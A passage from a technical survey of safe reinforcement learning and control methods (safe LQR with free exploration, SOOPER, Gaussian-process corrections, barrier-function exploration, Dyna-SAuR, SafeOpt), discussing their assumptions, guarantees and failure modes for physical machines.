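A second machine with a = 1.4 and b = 2 also moves to 0.6 on average from x = 1 with an input of −0.4. Data from a fixed linear policy with K = 0.4 could not distinguish the two machines, because they reveal only a − b·K, which is 0.6 for both. But at x = 2 with an input of −1.4, the second machine moves to 0 on average, while the first moves to 0.6. Because the truncated input is not a fixed multiple of the state, data from both parts of the policy determine a and b separately.

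The first paper of the pair, *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024), calls this effect "free exploration". The benchmark controller, which knows a and b, also truncates its inputs, so the resulting variation adds nothing to the regret.

A rough calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose the controller adds random variation of typical size e to its input. After T steps, its error in b is about 1/(e·√T). Near the best policy, small departures cost in proportion to their square, so there are two costs to balance:

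- The variation itself costs about e²·T in total.
- Acting on slightly wrong estimates costs about T · 1/(e²·T), which is 1/e².

Choosing e² = 1/√T gives the best compromise and makes the total of order √T, which is also the rate for learning without a constraint.

A safe controller must also keep a margin from the limit, in proportion to its error. If the best policy operates at the limit, the resulting performance loss is proportional to the margin, not to its square. This adds T · 1/(e·√T), or √T/e, to the total loss. The best compromise then uses more variation and gives a total loss of the order of T^(2/3). But if the truncation already supplies variation of a fixed size, the e²·T term disappears and the margin adds only about √T.

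By the same calculation, an unconstrained learner would have only logarithmic regret if it could get its variation without adding regret. The safe learner does get its variation this way, but the safety margin cancels the benefit, so its regret grows at the ordinary rate.

The free exploration depends on noise large enough to take the machine to states where the truncation applies, which start at x = 1 in the example. If the noise never exceeded 0.3, a machine starting at 0 would never get past 0.75, so the limits would never affect the controller. But then the learner would need almost no safety margin and could explore as if there were no constraint.

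The 2024 paper proved the √T rate only for noise with a wide enough range. For other noise, it proved a rate of T^(2/3). The 2025 paper showed that, for truncated linear controllers, the limits are always either tight enough to speed up learning or loose enough to make little difference.

The proofs cover machines with one state and one input, and no limits on the input. Schiffer and Janson expect many of the results to extend to more dimensions but haven't proved it. A drone with six state components may run into a limit that affects only one of them, and the truncation might then reveal some of the hidden parameters but not others.

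### Which premise gives way

None of these results contradicts (3), because every learner in them gets its data from its own runs. But the argument also implicitly assumes that safe policies produce poorer data than unconstrained ones. Schiffer and Janson's machine is a counterexample, since the limit makes the policy yield information that a linear policy would not.

Premise (2) is true only near a safety limit. A policy that stays far from every limit can be certified with a crude model, which is why the drug study can begin with large increases in dose. When there is little slack, a small error in the model can change whether a policy is judged safe, so the learner needs precise measurements while it is still restricted to cautious actions. The inverse-square term in Shi and colleagues' bound reflects the difficulty that (2) adds in this situation.

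Huang and colleagues formally keep (1), but because their constraint is on the average, a certified mixture can include any policy, so (1) rules out little. Xiong and colleagues drop (1) by allowing some violations. Neither result helps with a constraint that must hold at every step. SageDynX works under all three premises for such a constraint and still needs nearly as little data as learning without the constraint. Its data requirement nearly matches the bandit bound, so the premises do not imply (4) as far as data is concerned.

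Some of the evidence for (4) also doesn't come from the premises. Learners need extra data to resolve near-ties and locate the limit even when they are told what they may do.

For data, (4) is not true in general. A safe learner can need many more trials than one without safety constraints, especially if it starts near the limit or has to plan far ahead, but it can also learn just as fast.

### What the combination does cost

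The case for (4) is stronger when it comes to assumptions. Shi and colleagues list what their learner must have besides the linear model:

- It must know one safe way of acting, together with its safety values.
- It must know which states each action can lead to, though not how likely they are. If it wrongly thinks that an action might lead to an unsafe state, it will never try that action, which might be the best one. If it overlooks an unsafe state, it will sooner or later end up there.
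- It must be able to move gradually from the known safe action towards any other, without a gap in between.
- Rewards and later states must change smoothly with the features, so that an action close to the best one is also nearly as good.

They argue that without these assumptions, a safe learner can't in general keep its regret from growing in proportion to the number of steps.

Xiong and colleagues prove a lower bound on safety violations when the learner has no known safe way of acting. They consider machines with one safe branch that gives no reward and many others that give high reward but may be slightly unsafe. On some of these machines, one of the high-reward branches is safe. A learner that avoids all of them would miss nearly all the reward there, so the learner has to try them, including on the machine where they are all unsafe. If a learner's average regret stays below a fixed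 fraction of the possible reward on all machines, its total violation on at least one machine must be at least proportional to √(S·T).

Neither learning alone nor staying safe alone requires a safe policy at the start. A learner without safety constraints can begin with any policy, however bad, and a controller with a known model can compute a safe policy if one exists.

It is harder to say whether learning safely takes more computation, because learning and staying safe can each be difficult alone. With known dynamics and no constraint, the best controller for Schiffer and Janson's kind of problem has a simple formula. With limits on the state, it no longer does, even if a and b are known, so this difficulty comes from the constraint alone. Learning can also be difficult without any constraint, since optimal dual control is intractable in general.

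Moldovan and Abbeel proved that exploring while keeping a way back is NP-hard, which comes closer to showing that combining learning with safety adds difficulty. With a known map, the robot in their proof would only need to find an ordinary route home. But the result doesn't show that safe exploration is harder than optimal exploration without a safety constraint, which can also be intractable. In practice, an unconstrained learner can use a quick approximation and tolerate its mistakes, while a safe learner has to check every plan against the whole confidence set, or a large sample from it, before each move.

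A constraint usually lowers the best performance the final policy can achieve, even if the dynamics are known, so learning isn't the cause of that loss. Combining learning with safety adds a further loss only if the learner can't safely reach the best safe policy. Schiffer and Janson's machine has no such loss in the long run. Its regret is of the order of √T, so its average loss per step relative to the best truncated linear controller falls towards zero. Huang and colleagues' learner can also get arbitrarily close to the best safe policy, because no policy is completely out of its reach. But with a hard constraint at every step, a safe policy on the far side of a gap can stay out of reach permanently, even with more trials or faster computers.

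## Bringing in knowledge from outside the loop

If learning safely mainly requires assumptions, it matters which ones a designer has to make and what can support them. Even the drone example, with one unknown number, required an upper limit on b before the first trial. The designer of a real machine may have a simulator, recordings of old runs, a rough set of equations, or only a description of what counts as a crash.

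### A cautious policy that can take over

A policy trained in a simulator can be safe on the real machine if its designer allowed generously for the simulator's errors, but it will usually perform poorly. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from such a policy, called the prior policy. Its algorithm, SOOPER, explores with another policy and switches to the prior policy when exploring might become unsafe.

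"Safe" here means that the expected total cost of an episode stays within a budget. The designer assigns a numerical cost to harmful events, and later costs count for less. Before each action, the controller adds the cost so far to a cautious forecast of the cost still to come if it takes the exploring policy's action and then follows the prior policy. It takes that action only if the sum is below the budget, and otherwise the prior policy acts. For example, ignoring the discount for later costs, with a budget of 10, a cost so far of 6 and a forecast of 3, the exploring policy may act. If those figures are 7 and 3.5 a few steps later, the prior policy acts instead.

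The exploring policy therefore doesn't need its own certificate. The controller only has to estimate the expected cost of following the prior policy from the current state onward. SOOPER does this by simulating the prior policy with the model's best estimate of the dynamics and adding a penalty at each step in proportion to the model's uncertainty. If the penalty is large enough, the estimate stays above the true expected cost, so SOOPER doesn't have to search the confidence set for the worst-case dynamics.

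The exploring policy trains in simulation on the learned model. A simulated run ends as soon as the prior policy would have to take over, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would still earn. It can do better only by outperforming the prior policy within the budget. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will make later forecasts less pessimistic. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the learner received no signal that it kept triggering the prior policy, and its costs stayed high.

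They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes a known norm bound, known slope limits, Gaussian noise and a prior policy that stays within the budget under all dynamics in the initial confidence set. Under the same assumptions, the total regret after N episodes is at most on the order of Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ is the most information the episodes could provide. With a squared-exponential kernel, Γ grows slowly enough that the average regret per episode falls to zero. With a rougher kernel for which Γ grows like N^0.2, the bound would grow like N^1.2, which is faster than N, so it would not show that the average regret falls.

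The experiments used an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, with the disagreement between the networks as the error bar. In five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those the prior policy was trained on, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout and performed at least as well as any competing method that also did. In another test, it learned to swing up a pole from 64-by-64-pixel camera images, which would be far beyond a method that has to check a grid of states.

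Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions a second. The prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five repetitions, SOOPER ended with about twice the prior policy's reward and kept to the budget during learning. But hitting a tyre used up the budget in proportion to the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch used little of it. Such a budget suits a small car among tyres better than a drone among walls, and Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on particular states to future work.

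The prior policy also helps the learner find good behaviour. One navigation experiment halved the size of the goal and compared SOOPER with a method whose backup policy simply braked. When the exploring policy started from scratch, neither method learned the task within 200 episodes. When it started as a copy of the prior policy, both did, but the method with the brake, which keeps the robot safe without bringing it closer to the goal, learned more slowly.

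### A rough model with a learned correction

Many industrial processes already have a linear model that is accurate near the normal operating point, and a linear controller based on it. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* keeps both and learns only what the model leaves out. The assumed dynamics are

x′(t) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + g(x(t)),

where the designer knows A and B, and a Gaussian process learns the correction g.

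Because g depends only on the state, the method takes the effect of the inputs as known. This assumption removes much of the excitation problem that a fixed linear policy causes. It is a strong assumption, though, and the paper's own test on water tanks doesn't quite satisfy it. Water flows faster out of a fuller tank, so opening a valve has about 40 per cent more effect at the top of the permitted range than at the bottom.

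The certificate uses the linear controller's Lyapunov function v. A state passes if some permitted input makes v fall at a chosen rate for every correction within the error bars. For example, suppose a machine has one state variable and follows x′ = −x + u + g(x), where g is the correction and u must stay between −1 and 1. Suppose also that v = x² and that v must fall at a rate of at least 0.4·v. At x = 1, the strongest input towards zero is −1, and the condition becomes g(1) ≤ 1.8. If the best guess for g(1) is 0.5 and the error bound is 1.5, the worst case is 2.0 and the state fails. Once data have reduced the error bound to 1, the worst case is 1.5 and the state passes.

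This test covers only one step ahead, so model errors don't accumulate as they do in a long return plan. But when no permitted input passes, the controller can violate the condition at a penalty, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover those steps. The theorem also assumes that the machine can't leave the set of passing states. A falling v doesn't ensure this, because the machine could move to a state where v is lower but the model is worse and the test fails. Berkenkamp's 2017 algorithm avoids this problem by requiring a whole level set to pass.

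In 12 rounds of learning on a simulated machine with two states, the certified set grew by 27.7 per cent, and the machine never broke a limit. Almost all the growth came in the fourth round, when the model first became more accurate. Until then, the model's nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true correction at only 37 per cent of the test points. The average error was 0.68, while the multiplier of about 2.5 gave an average error bound of 0.45. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the machine stayed within its limits in those early rounds.

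Knowing the form of the correction would have helped more than choosing the multiplier carefully. The true correction in this test was quadratic. In a separate comparison on the same data, a Gaussian process with a quadratic kernel recovered it almost exactly, and its intervals contained the truth everywhere. With a squared-exponential kernel, the intervals had 34 per cent coverage.

The water-tank test was also a simulation. Three connected tanks had to keep their levels between 45 and 87 per cent, and the model started with 200 measurements from steady operation. The levels stayed in range for about 2,000 seconds. Without the safety condition, one dipped to 44.8 per cent. The full Gaussian process took 66.5 seconds per prediction, which is too slow for a controller that acts once a second. An approximation took about 0.03 seconds, but for one of the tanks its 95 per cent intervals contained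 the true value only 83 per cent of the time.

### Exploring when no input is certainly safe

Both methods so far begin with a policy that already works. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, do without one. They rely instead on a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. At every state, some input must be able to satisfy

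h′ ≥ −α(h),

where h′ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

Suppose α(h) = h. When h is 5, it may fall by at most 5 per second, and when h is 0.5, by at most 0.5 per second. At the edge, where h is 0, it may not fall at all, so the machine can approach the edge but not cross it. Unlike a Lyapunov function, which has to keep falling until the machine reaches its goal, a barrier function lets the machine move around inside the safe set, which suits a car in traffic. In one of Capone and colleagues' examples, h = z − 1.8·v, where z is the distance to the vehicle ahead in metres and v is the car's speed in metres per second. Keeping h from falling below 0 means the car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind.

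With known dynamics, a safety filter can replace each proposed input with the nearest one that satisfies the inequality. A learned model gives only a range for h′, so the filter of Capone and colleagues accepts an input only if the lower end of that range is at least −α(h) + ε/2, where ε is a safety margin. When the model is poor, there may be no such input. Most methods rule this situation out or switch to a backup policy.

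When the filter rejects every input, Capone and colleagues have the controller explore. It applies the input whose range for h′ has the highest upper end, because that input might raise h the most. It then measures the result, updates the model and tries the filter again. For example, let h = 2, α(h) = h and ε = 1, so the filter needs a lower bound on h′ of at least −1.5. If h′ could be anywhere from −4 to 3 when braking and from −3 to 0 when coasting, the filter rejects both. The controller brakes, because braking might raise h by 3 per second.

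Braking might also lower h by 4 per second, so it isn't obvious why this is safe. The proof goes as follows:

1. By assumption, every state has an input for which h′ is truly at least −α(h) + ε. The designer doesn't have to know which input it is.
2. The top of the range for the chosen input is at least as high as the true h′ of that good input. The bottom is at most −α(h) + ε/2, because the filter rejected it. The range is therefore at least ε/2 wide, and a measurement there has to be informative.
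3. A Gaussian process with a bounded norm can provide only a limited number of such measurements. After at most N of them, the filter finds an acceptable input everywhere in the safe set.
4. The machine moves at a limited speed, so h can't reach zero at once. If the measurements follow each other quickly enough, the controller collects all N before the machine reaches the edge.

The time between measurements must be shorter than ε/(2·L·N), where L is the fastest rate at which α(h) can change. With ε = 1, L = 10 per second and N = 500, the limit is a tenth of a millisecond. Halving ε at least quadruples N, so it cuts the permitted interval to an eighth or less. The published theorem reverses the inequality and gives a minimum interval, but the proof and the discussion both require fast sampling.

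This approach loosens the rule that data may come only from certified inputs. It allows uncertified ones because any input is harmless for a short enough time if the machine is some distance from the edge. For example, the drone whose motors may be wired backwards had no single command certified to return it to the middle, but it could run its motors for a hundredth of a second and see which way it moved.

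In exchange, the designer must know a lot about what the machine can do. A barrier function for the car is valid only if the brakes are strong enough, with some margin, at every speed and distance in the safe set. The designer has to guarantee this without knowing the car's dynamics. The method also requires a norm bound and an upper limit on how fast the state can change. "Safe" here means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the state remains in the safe set at all times.

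Capone and colleagues tested the method in simulation. The car started with no model of its dynamics, only ten data points for fitting the kernel's settings. It explored for about 6 seconds, after which the filter always found an acceptable input, and h stayed positive throughout the 100-second run. A quadrotor stopped exploring after about 2 seconds and then hovered. But both controllers took 100,000 measurements a second, compared with 60 for SOOPER's race car. The quadrotor could also accelerate at up to about 1,500 times gravity, which makes it much easier to satisfy the assumption that a good input always exists.

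The experimenters repeated the simulations at lower sampling rates, with 100 starting states each, and some runs left the safe set, though less often than when the controller explored with random inputs. The choice of input evidently helps even where the theorem no longer applies, but a real controller at an ordinary sampling rate would have no guarantee of safety.

### Learning the filter too

Barrier functions and backup policies are hard to find for machines with many joints. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, an algorithm that learns the safety filter along with the policy. The designer has to provide only a definition of failure and some initial data.

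Failure is easy to define, but the definition alone doesn't determine when a controller should intervene. A robot that has stumbled badly may be impossible to save even before it falls. Eisele and colleagues call a state viable if some policy can avoid failure from there for a given time with high probability. The filter has to keep the machine in viable states where the learned model is also reliable.

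Dyna-SAuR repeats these steps:

1. Train seven neural networks to predict the machine's next state from all the data so far. Where they are too uncertain, the model counts as unreliable.
2. Train the filter entirely on simulated runs of this model. It earns 1 point for every step that stays safe and within the reliable region. If it leaves, it loses 100 points and the run ends.
3. Train the control policy with the filter in place, both in the model and on the actual machine, for 40,000 real steps.
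4. Add the new data and start again with a fresh filter and a fresh policy.

At each state, the filter divides the possible actions in two and permits one side. For a cart whose motor force lies between −1 and 1, an output of 0.25 permits every force of at least −0.5. An output of 0.75 permits only forces of at least 0.5, and −0.75 permits only forces of −0.5 or lower. A small penalty on the size of the output stops the filter from forbidding more actions than necessary. In an earlier method, the filter set the dividing line without such a compact encoding, and Dyna-SAuR could not learn a reliable filter with that method.

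As the model improves, the reliable region grows and the filter can permit more, so the safe region and the model still grow together. But a neural network now replaces the certificate. The filter stops training when its simulated runs no longer get longer, a practical rule that doesn't prove safety. Dyna-SAuR therefore has no formal safety guarantee, and the evidence for its safety is the number of failures.

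The experiments used two simulated tasks, each with ten random seeds. In one, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal far from the initial data. Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure during training and performed best among the safe methods. In the other, a two-legged walker with 17 state components and 6 motors had to walk as fast as possible without tipping over. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three other methods. One of those methods ignored safety and achieved higher rewards than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks. On the walker, Dyna-SAuR performed well from the beginning but then stagnated, and the reliable region expanded less than on the cart.

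The initial data deserve as much attention as the failure count, which begins only after they are collected. The cart's data comprised 30,000 steps and came from a standard linear controller, which engineers normally compute from a machine's equations. The walker's data comprised 4 million steps, which would take 22 hours at 50 steps a second, and came from a partly trained policy that could already step and balance. In both cases, the experimenters replaced every second action with a random one to get more varied data, so the walker could well have fallen during this stage.

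So Dyna-SAuR doesn't need a backup policy while it learns, but something much like one had produced the data in these experiments. An engineer with a new walking robot would need a source for those 4 million steps of data.

### Tuning settings without a dynamics model

A designer can also remove the dynamics model from the loop. SafeOpt does this by treating a whole run of the controller as a single measurement. In the 2016 version by Berkenkamp and colleagues, each test flight of a quadrotor gives one number for performance and one for each safety constraint, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle.

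The original SafeOpt counted a setting as safe if its performance was good enough. This doesn't work well for robots, because a controller with very strong feedback may follow a path closely on average but overshoot and demand more than the motors can deliver. The 2016 version therefore models every constraint separately from performance. For the next flight, it picks the setting with the widest error bar among the certified settings that either might be the best or could allow new settings to be certified if their safety margins turned out well.

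A real flight includes the combined effects of every step, so prediction errors can't accumulate. The designer doesn't have to understand the dynamics but must supply at least one safe setting and a valid norm bound. The controller may contain parts that are hard to model, such as a camera system. "Safe" means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every flight meets all the constraints. Berkenkamp and colleagues used the method on a real quadrotor to tune linear and nonlinear controllers without unsafe flights.

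The method is less general as a result. It learns about the settings of one controller on one task, and it reduces the thousands of measurements from each flight to a few summary numbers. The theorem's limit on the number of flights also grows with the number of combinations of settings the learner can safely reach. With 20 values for each setting, two settings give 400 combinations and six give 64 million. Wendl and colleagues note that safe Bayesian optimisation is limited to a few parameters, whereas the neural networks in SOOPER have many thousands.

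Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid part of this problem by adding a context, a condition the learner can observe but not choose. They use flying speed as a context, so flights at one speed provide information about nearby speeds. The transfer is safe only if the kernel's length scale for speed is right.

### When the outside knowledge is wrong

Each of these methods relies partly on outside knowledge to keep the machine safe. For each method, the table gives an error that could make it unsafe even if the algorithm runs as designed.

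| Method | Supplied from outside | An error that could make it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | Cautious prior policy and initial model | The tyres have less grip than any model in the initial set allows, so the prior policy crashes too |
| Linear model with a correction | Linear model, controller and kernel | A valve has half the assumed effect |
| Exploration with a barrier function | Barrier function, norm bound and speed limit | The brakes are too weak at high speed, so no input is good enough |
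| Dyna-SAuR | Definition of failure and initial data | The networks agree on a wrong prediction |
| Safe tuning | Safe starting settings and norm bound | Performance changes more abruptly between settings than the bound allows |

Learning does not automatically correct such errors in time. In SOOPER, for example, the prior policy takes over when the budget is nearly used up. If that policy is worse than the designer thought, the error shows up when little of the budget is left to cover it. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* recommends checking regularly whether measurements fall inside the error bars as often as they should. This check takes little effort and is worth doing, but it tests the model only in states the machine has already visited.

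Too much caution is usually better than too little. Wendl and colleagues gave SOOPER three prior policies with different degrees of caution on the same task. SOOPER stayed within the budget with all three and eventually reached similar performance. An overcautious prior policy reduced its reward early on, whereas an overconfident one could have broken the constraint in the first episode. But excess caution is sometimes harder to recover from. For example, a norm bound that is far too high can prevent SafeOpt from taking a single step.

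The failure probability δ doesn't include the chance that the outside knowledge is wrong. Suppose δ is 1 per cent, and the designer of a race car thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its tyres have less grip than any model in the initial set. The designer can then claim only an 89 per cent probability that the guarantee holds. Reducing δ can't raise that figure above 90 per cent, but better evidence about the tyres can.
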